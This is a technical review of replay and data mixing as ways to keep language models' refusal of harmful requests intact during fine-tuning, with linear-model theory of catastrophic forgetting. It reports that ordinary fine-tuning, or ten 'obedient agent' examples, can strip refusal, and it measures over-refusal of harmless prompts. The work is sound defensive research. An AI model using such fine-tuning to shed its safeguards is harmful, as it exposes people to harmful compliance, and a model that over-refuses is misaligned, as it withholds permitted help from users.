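# Replay and data mixing as protection for safety behaviour during fine-tuning

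## Safety behaviour as an earlier task that fine-tuning can erase

Replay, or rehearsal, is the practice of training a neural network on examples of an earlier task while it learns a new one, so that it keeps the earlier skill. The simplest form is data mixing, in which the developer shuffles some of the old examples into the new training set. For language models, the earlier skill is often safe behaviour, especially refusing harmful requests. Developers add that behaviour late in training, and further training on an unrelated task can weaken it.

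A language model uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the model its general ability. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts x, each with a desired answer y, and adjusts the weights θ to lower the average of −log π_θ(y|x), where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model gives the answer. Safety training usually begins with fine-tuning on examples that include harmful requests paired with refusals. A second stage then typically tunes the model towards answers that people prefer. Companies and researchers who want a model for mathematics, code or medicine then fine-tune it again on their own data for that purpose, which is called the downstream task.

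Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if the data contain nothing harmful, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that had complied with almost none of the harmful test prompts complied with as many as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples. The damage varies widely with the task. In *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), a safety-trained Llama-2-7B complied with 66.0% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset), 46.4% after Python code, and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

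The effect was smaller in other experiments. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned models on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), mathematics data substantially weakened refusal in two models, though less than openly harmful data did. The results may vary partly because the models' original safety training was not equally thorough. Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves, with 10,000 examples, while Bach and colleagues used finished chat models that Meta and Alibaba had released. The test prompts also differed, so these numbers are poor evidence of a typical effect size.

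### Catastrophic forgetting and its oldest remedy

Neural networks lost old skills in this way long before chat models existed. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9). Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. French (1999), in the review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that within one to five rounds of practice on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network answered none of the ones correctly.

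People forget too, but more slowly. French contrasts the network with volunteers who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually. The network forgets faster because it stores everything in one shared set of weights. Training on the twos moves those weights to fit the twos, and the training objective has no penalty for doing badly on the ones. Much larger networks have the same weakness. A more recent review, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn continually.

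If the objective ignores the old facts, one remedy is to put some of them back into it. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins compared two ways of doing this in *Catastrophic forgetting, rehearsal and pseudorehearsal*. Rehearsal retrains the network on some of the old items alongside the new ones. Pseudorehearsal is for when the old items are no longer available. Before the new training starts, the experimenter feeds random inputs to the network and records its outputs, then rehearses these input-output pairs as if they were old data. The network's own outputs replace the missing training data, an idea that has come back with language models.

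A low test score can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost. It often relearned the material very quickly, although later researchers found cases of deeper loss.

The loss of refusal often seems to be shallow. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent. The share of harmful prompts it resisted fell from 100% to 0%. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions, and fine-tuned the obedient model on those ten pairs. Resistance returned to about 99%, without any of the original safety data. Ten refusals can hardly reteach a model which requests are harmful, so most of that knowledge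 must have survived.

Measurements inside the network also show that "erased" is too strong a word for much of what happens. After harmless fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues still found a signal for refusal that grew through the middle and late layers of the model, but a signal for compliance now rose earlier and ended higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning similarly suppressed refusal in models that take sound as input but left the detection of harm in place. For replay, keeping an existing link between recognising harm and refusing should take far fewer examples than building that recognition from nothing.

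### Safety training as task 1

Alssum and colleagues state the analogy with the addition network formally. Task 1 is safety training on a dataset D_safe, which produces the weights θ_safe. Task 2 is the downstream task, and training on its dataset D_user moves the weights from θ_safe to θ*. If L_safe is the loss on the safety data, the aim is to learn task 2 while keeping L_safe(θ*) close to L_safe(θ_safe). Plain fine-tuning minimises only the loss on D_user, so L_safe can drift. Replay adds the loss on a sample of task 1 data to the objective.

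The picture is useful, and it is the one in which theorists can prove things, but it fits safety badly in two places.

One is the data. Replay in the strict sense needs examples from D_safe, and developers rarely publish them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, a study of replay with model-written data, worked with four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and could obtain the original safety data for just one, OLMo2. Alssum and colleagues had the original data only because they had done the safety training themselves. Most of what the literature on language models calls replay therefore uses a replacement, and the replay set can come from three places:

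- original data, a sample of the examples that the developer used in safety training;
- substitute data, usually a public safety dataset such as BeaverTails or Aegis, which other people assembled for other purposes;
- self-generated data, prompts and answers that the model itself writes before fine-tuning, much as in pseudorehearsal.

A formula in *GR-SAP* shows what a replacement can get wrong. Let the original data consist of prompts from a distribution D_s with answers from μ_s, and the replay set of prompts from D̂ with answers from P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions, then splits into two parts:

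KL(original ‖ replay) = KL(D_s ‖ D̂) + E_{x∼D_s} [ KL(μ_s(·|x) ‖ P(·|x)) ]

The first part measures how far the replay prompts differ from the original ones, and the second measures how far the answers differ on the original prompts. Fang and colleagues state this identity for self-generated data, but it holds for any replay set. Both parts are zero for a faithful sample of the original data, while a substitute set can differ in both prompts and answers. With self-generated data, the answers come from the safety-trained model, so the second part is small to the extent that the safety training worked. Fang and colleagues call it negligible because large models can represent their training data well. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and their models did answer some of the self-written harmful requests unsafely, typically in less than 10% of the generated set. Fang and colleagues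 sensibly rewrote those answers as safe ones before training, so part of their replay set teaches the model to answer safely where it previously did not.

If the later stage of task 1 used human preferences, replaying even the original examples would not reproduce the task exactly, because training on written answers differs from training on preferences.

The two cases also differ in what counts as success. The addition network had 17 old facts to keep, and an experimenter could rehearse all of them. A chat model should refuse harmful requests in any wording, including requests that no one has yet written and ones that resemble the downstream task. Protecting the replayed prompts is useful only if the protection extends to these other requests.

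Bach and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on the whole model. They seek the lowest task loss among weights inside a "safety basin", a connected region around the safety-trained weights where the model's rate of complying with harmful prompts stays at or below a threshold. The model must stay inside the basin at every step of training, and earlier work suggests that the basin's edge is sharp. Ordinary continual learning instead adds a penalty or some replayed examples to the loss of the new task. The constraint describes the goal better than an average loss over D_safe does, but it is hard to use because checking it takes many safety evaluations at shifted weights and provides no gradient for training. A replay loss takes little compute and is differentiable, which helps explain its popularity.

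### Three measures

Forgetting is the rise in error on task 1 that training on task 2 causes. For a sequence of N tasks, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, a study of ways to reduce forgetting without replay, write it in terms of accuracy. With a_{t,j} for the accuracy on task j after training stage t,

F = 1/(N−1) · Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} ( max_{j≤t<N} a_{t,j} − a_{N,j} ).

For two tasks, this reduces to a_{1,1} − a_{2,1}, the accuracy on the old task before the new training minus the accuracy after it. The difference can be negative, because training on the new task sometimes improves accuracy on the old one.

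For safety, the usual error is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts with which the model complies. If H is the set of test prompts,

ASR = (1/|H|) · Σ_{x∈H} 1[the judge rates the answer to x unsafe],

where the judge is normally another language model and the bracket counts 1 if its verdict is "unsafe" and 0 otherwise. The Qwen model that went from 2.1% to 12.7% thus shows forgetting of 10.6 percentage points. Comparisons between papers need care, since each has its own prompts and judge. Guo and colleagues test on one collection of harmful prompts, Bach and colleagues on another, and Alssum and colleagues average over three.

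A model that refuses every request is useless, but it scores a perfect 0% on ASR because it never gives an unsafe answer, so every term in the sum is zero. The over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses, identifies such a model by giving it a score of 100%. The test sets favour prompts that merely look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

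Alssum and colleagues measured both rates after fine-tuning on mathematics data mixed with 10% harmful examples. The plainly fine-tuned model had an ASR of 76.7% and refused 1.3% of the harmless prompts. Replaying stored safety examples reduced ASR to 2.3%, with over-refusal at 14.4%. A third model was trained without safety examples, but with its internal activations kept close to those of the safety-trained model. It had an ASR of 2.7% and an over-refusal rate of 3.0%. The two protected models therefore had similar ASRs, but the replay model refused nearly five times as many harmless prompts.

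### What "1% replay" can mean

The mixing fraction is the share of training examples that are replayed. Papers often report a percentage that measures something else, and the two figures can differ greatly.

Fang and colleagues define r as the safety share of the whole mixture, so out of N training examples, rN are safety examples and (1−r)N come from the downstream task. Their default is r = 0.1, which gives the safety term in the training objective a weight of r/(1−r), or about 0.11, relative to the task term. Alssum and colleagues count safety examples as a percentage of the task data, so their 5% means 250 safety examples added to 5,000 others, or 4.8% of the mixture. The choice of definition makes little difference at this size, but 50% would mean half of the mixture under the first definition and a third under the second.

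Fine-tuning normally computes the loss only on the answer tokens, so prompt tokens don't contribute to it directly. If the software averages the loss over all answer tokens in a batch, examples with long answers get more weight than those with short ones.

Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics and then on law, replaying examples from a store of 500 mathematics problems during the law stage. They set the amount of replay as a share of all input tokens. The law examples had long prompts and very short answers, while the mathematics examples had worked solutions. The last column of the table is calculated from the second. If replay makes up a share s of the supervised tokens, the average loss per mathematics token has the weight s/(1−s) relative to the average loss per law token.

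| Mathematics, share of input tokens | Mathematics, share of supervised tokens | Weight of mathematics relative to law |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 11% | about 0.12 |
| 5% | about 38% | about 0.6 |
| 10% | about 56% | about 1.3 |

In the run with "10% replay", more than half of the supervised tokens came from the old task. The 1% run is the easiest to misread, because about a ninth of its supervised tokens were old. Mathematics accuracy was 74.8% before the law stage. After it, accuracy was 70.9% without replay and 74.5% with 1% replay, so replay prevented nearly all the forgetting, but with about a ninth of the tokens rather than a hundredth. Kleiman and colleagues point out that token counts also don't measure how strongly the replayed examples affect the weights.

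Repeating stored examples adds another ambiguity. In another of their experiments, on a sequence of text-classification tasks, Kleiman and colleagues stored 20 examples of each earlier task and added eight stored examples to every batch of 32 new ones. During the second task, the 20 stored examples equal 2% of the 1,000 new ones, but replay makes up 20% of every batch. Each stored example appears about 124 times on average over that task's 310 updates.

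Safety data can make up a much smaller or larger share of the supervised tokens than of the examples. Suppose that 10% of the examples are refusals of 30 tokens each. The refusals supply about 2% of the supervised tokens if the downstream task is mathematics with solutions of 150 tokens, but about 77% if the task is to label film reviews with a single token. Some methods, such as the replay method of Alssum and colleagues, also multiply the safety term by a separate constant, so the number of examples no longer determines its weight.

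## Linear models: how much replay removes forgetting completely

In a linear model, training ends at the same weights whatever the mixing fraction, so it doesn't matter what "1% replay" is a percentage of. Forgetting disappears once the replay set contains enough independent examples. The proof is short, but it relies on assumptions that language model fine-tuning meets only roughly.

### How a new task disturbs an old one

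A linear model multiplies each of an input's d numbers by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is w·x. A task consists of a matrix X, with one input per row, and a list y of target outputs. The task's rank r is the number of independent directions among the inputs. For example, ten thousand inputs that are all mixtures of the same 50 have rank at most 50.

In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) assume that every task has r < d. The model is then overparameterised, and infinitely many weight settings fit any one task exactly. They also assume that the tasks are jointly realisable, meaning that some weights w* fit all of them, and that the learner trains on each task until the error reaches zero.

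When gradient descent trains a linear model until it fits the current task, it ends at the solution nearest to the starting weights. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the rows of X, the task's inputs. Each step therefore changes the weights by a combination of those inputs, and so the total change is also such a combination. Any other solution differs from the final weights by a vector perpendicular to all the inputs, so by Pythagoras it lies further from the start.

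Let w₀ be the starting weights and w₁ the weights after the old task. Because w* fits that task too, the error in the weights follows a simple rule:

w₁ − w* = P₁(w₀ − w*)

Here P₁ is a projection. It deletes the part of a vector that lies in the span of the old inputs (the set of all their combinations) and keeps the rest. Training corrects the weights in the directions that the data constrain and leaves the other directions alone. The new task does the same with its own projection:

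w₂ − w* = P₂P₁(w₀ − w*)

A projection never lengthens a vector, so the second task leaves the model at least as close to w* as before. The model can still get worse at the old task. After training on the old task, the remaining error was perpendicular to every old input, so it had no effect on the old outputs. Training on the new task removes part of that error, and the rest is usually no longer perpendicular to the old inputs.

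Evron and colleagues prove that learning two tasks in sequence avoids forgetting for every possible set of labels only if each principal angle between the tasks' inputs is 0° or 90°. Principal angles compare the spans of the two sets of inputs one pair of directions at a time, so the directions in each pair must either coincide or be perpendicular. When each task is learned once, forgetting is worst at 45°. At that angle, the average loss over the two tasks can reach 1/8 if the data and w* are scaled so that the loss can't exceed 1.

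### The span condition

When the learner mixes some old examples into the new task's data, the model fits each replayed input z twice, with weights w₁ after the old task and w₂ after training on the mixture. Both z·w₁ and z·w₂ equal the same target, so z·u = 0, where u = w₂ − w₁ is the whole update. The update is therefore perpendicular to every replayed input and to everything in their span.

Take any old input x, replayed or not, and split it into a part inside that span and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part can contribute to x·u, which is the change in the model's output at x. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths) then gives

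|change in output at x| ≤ (distance of x from the span of the replay set) × (length of u).

If x lies in the span, the distance is zero and the output doesn't change, even if the learner never replayed x itself. For an old task of rank r, any r independent examples span all the old inputs, so replaying them removes forgetting completely, both on the old training data and on any test input that is a linear combination of the old inputs. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on the size of the old dataset, but copies of the same example count only once. If the old inputs come from a continuous distribution over an r-dimensional space, r random draws are independent with probability one, so the learner doesn't have to choose them carefully.

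Replay shrinks only the first of the bound's two factors. The update u is the shortest vector that fits the new task and is perpendicular to the replay set. Each replayed example adds a condition, so replay can lengthen u but not shorten it. The step from w₁ to any joint solution meets all the conditions, so u is never longer than the distance from w₁ to the nearest joint solution. If the model already comes close to solving the new task, that distance may be small, and forgetting is then small even without replay.

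A model with three weights can show both factors. Let w* = (1, 1, 1). The old task has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), each with target 1, and training from zero reaches w₁ = (1, 1, 0). The new task has one input, (2, 1, 2), with target 5, for which the model currently outputs 3. The learner never trains on the blended input in the table, (0.8, 0.6, 0), which tests the old task.

| Replay set | Length of update | Change at first old example | Change at second old example | Change at blended input | Bound at blended input |
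|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| First old example | 0.89 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Both old examples | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying one example halves the damage at the blended input, which is mostly made of that example. The second old example is unprotected and does worse than it did without replay, because the update can no longer move along the first direction and has to move further along the other two. The total squared error on the old task still falls, from 0.25 to 0.16, but *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can rise for other pairs of tasks. With both examples in the replay set, the update is at its longest and the old outputs don't change.

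The mixing fraction does not affect the final weights, whether the two old examples make up half of the training data or a thousandth of it. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) proves that, for any losses whose tasks share a solution, the sum of the task losses has the same set of minimisers whatever positive weight each task gets. In the linear case, gradient descent also reaches the same member of that set, because reweighting the examples changes how far each step moves along each input but adds no new directions.

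Training might take much longer to reach that point, though. The update is only guaranteed to be perpendicular to the replay set once training has converged. Before then, the new data push the outputs on the replayed examples off target, and the replayed examples pull them back, but only weakly if their weight is small. A fine-tuning run that stops after a few passes over the data may end before those outputs are back on target.

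Fewer than r independent examples can't give the same guarantee. Suppose some old input x has a part v outside the span of the replay set. A new task could have an input v + q, where q is a direction that the old task never constrained and in which the model's weights are wrong. Fitting this input moves the weights along v + q, which changes the output at x. A smaller replay set may be enough for a particular new task, and a task whose inputs are all perpendicular to the old ones needs no replay. But a replay set chosen before the new task is known needs r independent examples.

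### Going back to whole tasks

Evron and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that trains on one task at a time without a replay set. Only the order of the tasks varies. They measured forgetting as the average squared loss over the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1, and asked how large it can get after k rounds of training. In the table, T is the number of different tasks, and r_max and r_avg are their largest and average ranks.

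| Order of the tasks | Worst-case forgetting after k rounds |
|---|---|
| Each task once, in an adversary's order | approaches 1 as k grows |
| Two tasks in alternation | about 1/(2e(k−1)) |
| Three or more tasks in a fixed cycle, after more than T cycles | at least T²/(24ek); at most the smaller of T²/√k and T²(d − r_max)/(2k) |
| A random task each round, on average | at most 9(d − r_avg)/k |

The adversary makes consecutive tasks very similar. In two dimensions, a single task at right angles to the remaining error would eliminate it. If 30 tasks turn the error by 3° each, the error keeps 96% of its length and ends up pointing in a direction that the first task had fully corrected. The adversary places most of the tasks close to the first one, so the final weights fail on nearly all of them.

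In the cyclic and random orders, the learner keeps returning to old tasks, and forgetting gradually disappears. Revisiting a whole task is a form of replay that uses all of the old data but trains on each task separately instead of mixing them. Each visit projects the error again. In the three-weight example, training on the old task and then the new one a second time reduces the squared error on the old task from 0.25 to 0.08, and each further cycle reduces it by the same factor of about three. Mixing in two old examples brought it to zero in a single round. Alternation is slower because each visit finds the nearest solution to one task, while training on the mixture finds a solution to both.

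For two alternating tasks, forgetting shrinks at a guaranteed rate even when the weights barely improve. If the tasks are nearly identical, the distance to w* can fall arbitrarily slowly, but the remaining error hardly affects the outputs on either task. After ten cycles, worst-case forgetting is below 0.01.

The bound for random orders grows with the number of weights d, so for a model with billions of weights it guarantees nothing until the learner has gone through billions of tasks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*. They showed that training on a task to convergence is the same as taking one step of stochastic gradient descent, with step size 1, on a different loss equal to half the squared distance from w to the task's nearest solution. Results about the last step of stochastic gradient descent therefore apply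 to forgetting. Their first bound falls as 1/k^(1/4), whatever the dimension, rank or number of tasks. Their second falls faster, as the smaller of √(d − r_avg)/k and √(T·r_avg)/k, but depends on those quantities.

They also proved the first forgetting rate for random task orders without repeats, which is the smaller of 1/T^(1/4) and (d − r_avg)/T. So shuffling alone prevents catastrophic forgetting if the sequence is long enough.

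Later work closed the gap for random orders with repeats. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to 1/√k, and *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) improved it to 1/k^(3/4). The second paper studies the Kaczmarz method of 1937, which solves a system of linear equations by taking one equation at a time and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. The learner here makes the same update when a task has one example. Dereziński and Dong's follow-up, *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026), proved the optimal rate of 1/k, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof that covers more step sizes.

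With the data and w* scaled as before, and loss defined as half the squared error, the 2025 bound of 2/k^(1/4) guarantees an average loss of 0.01 only after 1.6 billion rounds. Schliserman and Koren's theorem gives a bound of 4.5/k, which guarantees the same loss after 450 rounds.

None of these rates for random task orders fits a chat model, which normally goes through safety training only once, before any downstream task. Evron and colleagues (2025) point out that real tasks often change gradually instead of arriving in random order, and the adversary's sequence is gradual too. The span condition is more relevant for a developer with one old task and one new one.

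### The memory that perfect retention needs

Storing r examples is one way to keep the old task intact, but another kind of summary might take less memory. Peng and colleagues asked what any such summary must contain. Their "ideal continual learner" keeps the set of all weights that solve every task so far, and searches only that set when the next task arrives. If the tasks share a solution, this learner never forgets.

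They argue that a learner's records must identify every solution of the old task. Suppose that some weights ŵ solve both the old task and the new one. If the records don't establish that ŵ solves the old task, the learner has no basis for choosing ŵ over the many other solutions of the new task. The learner can't predict which solution of the old task it will need, so its records must identify them all.

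In linear regression, a single solution and a basis for the directions that the old data leave free determine all the other solutions. The basis has d − r vectors of d numbers each. The r independent examples provide the same information, because the free directions are exactly those perpendicular to all of them. Storing the examples takes less memory when r is small. With d = 1,000 and r = 50, they take about 50,000 numbers, against about 950,000 for the free directions. As more tasks arrive, the set of examples grows and the set of free directions shrinks. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that storing the free directions can take memory of order d², and that the appeal of replay is storing far fewer than d examples.

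The ideal learner fails badly when no joint solution exists. In an example by Peng and colleagues, the solutions of two tasks form parallel sets that never meet, and the learner never leaves the first set and learns nothing from the second task. Replay with data mixing would instead settle on a compromise, and the mixing fraction would affect which one.

Peng and colleagues also bound the error of ordinary rehearsal for losses that need not be linear. If the learner keeps s random examples of each old task and finds the best weights for the mixture, the excess error shrinks roughly as √(n log n / s), where n is the number of weights. The bound does not depend on which random examples the learner keeps. It is only informative when s is well above n log n. For a model with seven billion weights, that would take a replay set of many billions of examples, so the bound is of little use for language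 models. The linear result needs only r examples because it relies on the structure of the old inputs, which the general bound does not take into account.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, proved a lower limit on memory for any method at all, including methods that never store an example. Their learner meets a sequence of classification tasks, draws as much data as it likes from each, and carries only a limited number of bits from one task to the next. At the end its error must be at most ε on every task. The tasks are jointly realisable, as before: one rule from a known class labels them all correctly. Let v be the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way) and b the number of bits needed to write down one input. For some classes, a learner that sees k + 1 tasks once each needs memory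 of order

k·v·b/ε bits.

Learning a single task to error ε takes roughly v/ε examples of b bits each. In these hard cases, then, the learner can do little better than store a full training set for every task. The correct rule takes only about v·b bits to write down, so with ten tasks and an allowed error of 1%, the learner must store about a thousand times as many bits as the rule requires, ignoring constant factors.

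In the hard cases, the early tasks contain many items, all labelled 1. The final task adds many items labelled 0 that surround the items of just one early task. To separate the two groups, the learner needs a precise record of that early task. It can't predict which early task this will be, so it has to store all of them in detail.

Going through the sequence more than once can reduce the memory needed. Chen and colleagues' algorithm makes c passes and needs about (k/ε)^(2/c)·v·b bits, up to logarithmic factors. With 4·log(k/ε) passes, or 28 in the ten-task example, the memory is close to what a single task requires. The algorithm trains a new classifier on each pass, concentrating on the data that earlier classifiers got wrong, and takes a majority vote at the end. The vote is essential because a learner that must output a single rule from the original class still needs about k·v·b/(c³ε)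 bits. Chen and colleagues took the result as a sign that replay may be the most promising of the usual remedies for forgetting.

Linear regression never needs more than d stored examples for perfect retention, because the inputs span at most d dimensions however many tasks the learner has seen. In the hard classes of Chen and colleagues, the required memory keeps growing with every task. Linear regression avoids this growth only because the model is linear, so preserving its outputs on a few inputs also preserves its outputs on all their linear combinations.

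## Linear models: when a small replay set helps and when it does harm

A replay set with fewer than r independent examples leaves part of the old task unprotected. It may still reduce forgetting, but for some pairs of tasks it increases it, even when the data contain no errors and training runs to convergence. The harm is easiest to see when the two tasks contradict each other.

### Tasks that demand different answers

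In *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning*, Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami (2024) drop the assumption that the tasks are jointly realisable. The old task's labels come from true weights w₁* and the new task's from different weights w₂*. In both tasks, each input has p coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model has p weights and first fits n examples of the old task exactly. Starting from those learned weights (a warm start), it then fits n examples of the new task together with m of the old examples.

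Evron and colleagues measured forgetting on the old training examples. Here it is the rise in test error, the expected squared error on fresh inputs from the old task. For inputs of this kind, the test error equals the squared distance between the model's weights and w₁*. Let D be the squared distance between w₁* and w₂*, and let both have squared length W. If the labels contain no noise and p is at least n + m + 2, the expected forgetting is

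(n/p) · (1 + m/(p − n − m − 1)) · D − (n/(p − m)) · (1 − n/p) · W.

The D term is the damage from disagreement between the tasks. The W term is a benefit, because further training data also move the weights closer to what the tasks have in common. Both terms grow with m, so the effect of replay depends on which grows faster. Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) had already derived the formula for m = 0 in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*. They point out that forgetting can be negative on test data, but not on perfectly fitted training data.

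The table gives the expected forgetting for p = 1,000, n = 100 and W = 1.

| Disagreement D | No replay | 50 old examples | All 100 old examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same true weights) | −0.090 | −0.095 | −0.100 |
| 0.8 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 2 (perpendicular true weights) | 0.110 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| 4 (opposite true weights) | 0.310 | 0.329 | 0.350 |

Replay helps when the tasks agree and does harm when they disagree strongly. The effect changes sign at D = W(p − n)(p − n − m − 1)/(p(p − m)), which is 0.80 for m = 100. At that value, the angle between the two sets of true weights is about 53°.

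At D = 2, if all 100 old training examples are replayed, the squared error on them ends at zero, compared with about 0.12 without replay. The damage is on inputs the model has never trained on. These can point in any of 1,000 directions, while the replay set spans at most 100, so the span condition doesn't protect them.

The damage grows because old and new inputs overlap. Random inputs in 1,000 dimensions are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. If an old input and a new one share a direction along which the two tasks need different weights, the model can produce both required outputs only by using the differences between the inputs. That takes a larger change in the weights, and much of the extra change is wrong for both tasks. At D = 2, replaying all the old examples raises the test error from 1.010 to 1.025 on the old task and from 0.990 to 1.025 on the new one. The model can't learn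 to treat the two kinds of input differently because nothing in an input shows which task it belongs to.

Replay increases forgetting much more in a model with few spare weights. With p = 250 and D = 2, replaying all 100 examples raises forgetting from 0.56 to 2.03. With p = 10,000, forgetting rises only from 0.0101 to 0.0102.

The effect of replay also depends on the warm start. If the learner resets the weights to zero before training on the mixture, the formula's second term becomes (m/p) · W. At D = 2 and p = 1,000, forgetting then falls from 0.200 without replay to 0.125 with all 100 old examples. Replay helps far more after a reset because the replay set is then the model's only source of information about the old task, whereas a warm-started model's weights already encode those 100 examples.

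Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks. Wider networks forgot less even without stored images, and storing images helped them less, as the linear formula would suggest. The researchers then divided a fixed amount of memory between stored images and a larger network. Average accuracy was 56.6% when nearly all the memory went to images, 63.8% when all of it went to the network, and 71.9% with the best split, which gave 60% to images. These networks had a separate output layer for each task, which removes much of the conflict that arises when a linear model fits every task with one set of weights.

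### Tasks that one set of weights can solve

When D = 0, the formula's value falls steadily as m grows, so replay always helps. That result depends on the inputs being random and favouring no direction. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues keep the tasks jointly realisable, so the answers don't conflict, but let the inputs lie in chosen directions. Replay can then do harm.

An example with three inputs shows how this can happen. Let x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (1, 1, 1)/√3 and x₃ = (0, 0, 1), and let the true weights be (0, 0, 1). The old task consists of x₁ and x₂, and the new task consists of x₃. Training on the old task from zero weights gives (0, 1/2, 1/2), which fits both old inputs. The model then trains on x₃ with one of three replay sets.

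| Replay set | Final weights | Squared error at x₁ | Squared error at x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 1/2, 1) | 0 | 1/12 |
| x₂ | (−1/4, 1/4, 1) | 1/16 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Without replay, the update moves only along x₃, which is perpendicular to x₁, so the output at x₁ does not change and all the error is on x₂. A developer who looks for the forgotten example would find x₂ and replay it. To keep the output at x₂ fixed, the update then has to compensate along the first two coordinates, which introduces an error on x₁.

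The exchange lowers the total squared error if each example counts once, because 1/16 is less than 1/12, but raises it once x₁ occurs in two old tasks and x₂ in only one. With ten old tasks that all contain x₁, the average squared error per old task is 1/120 without replay and 1/16 with x₂ in the replay set, which is 7.5 times as high. Adding x₁ to the replay set as well brings the error to zero. Forgetting therefore first rises and then falls as the replay set grows.

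Mahdaviyeh and colleagues generalise this to a worst case. For any number T of tasks and any number of weights from three up, they construct a sequence in which average forgetting shrinks in proportion to 1/T without replay, but stays above a fixed level if the learner replays one particular example. All the inputs have the same length, so the harm doesn't come from a few oversized examples. It does depend on an unlucky choice of replay example, the one that shifts the error onto the most frequent input.

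A random choice can do harm as well. Consider an old task that leaves just one direction free. After training on it, the error in the weights lies entirely along that direction, where it has no effect on the old outputs. Call its squared length a². Training on the new data, with or without replay, projects this error and leaves a share x of its squared length. Of what remains, a part with squared length x²a² still lies along the free direction. The other part lies in the span of the old inputs and causes forgetting of

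x(1 − x) · a².

The model forgets nothing if the new data correct none of the error (x = 1), because the weights don't move, or if they correct all of it (x = 0), because the model reaches the true weights. Forgetting is worst at x = 1/2, which corresponds to the 45° angle that Evron and colleagues found.

Each replayed example can only lower x. If x starts below 1/2, replay reduces forgetting. If x starts close to 1, a few replayed examples push it towards 1/2, and forgetting rises. Forgetting falls again only once the replay set is large enough to push x well below 1/2.

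The average-case theorem of Mahdaviyeh and colleagues uses a task pair of the second kind. The old task covers all but one of d dimensions, and the new task has a single input direction that lies almost entirely within the span of the old inputs. The new task therefore corrects very little of the remaining error, and x starts just below 1. For such a pair, replaying m randomly chosen old examples increases expected forgetting on fresh inputs if m is neither too small nor too large relative to d. With d = 1,000, the proof covers replay sets of 10 to 66 examples.

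In a three-dimensional version, the new input makes an angle of about 7° with the span of the old inputs, and forgetting without replay is 0.016a². Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replaying one random old example raises expected forgetting by at least 40%. An exact calculation gives 0.062a², about four times the value without replay. The largest possible value is 0.25a². The increase is therefore proportionally large, but the model would have forgotten very little without replay.

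They also prove that if every principal angle between the free directions of the two tasks is at least 45°, replaying any number of old examples never increases forgetting, averaged over random true weights. In the formula above, this condition means that x starts at 1/2 or below. The proof still works if we exclude the zero angles that come from directions free in both tasks, because neither the new task nor any replayed example moves the weights along those directions. Without this exclusion, the condition would fail for any model with more weights than the two tasks' ranks combined, since such a model always has a direction that is free in both. Replay is also harmless if the model would forget nothing without it, since the replayed examples then have no error to correct.

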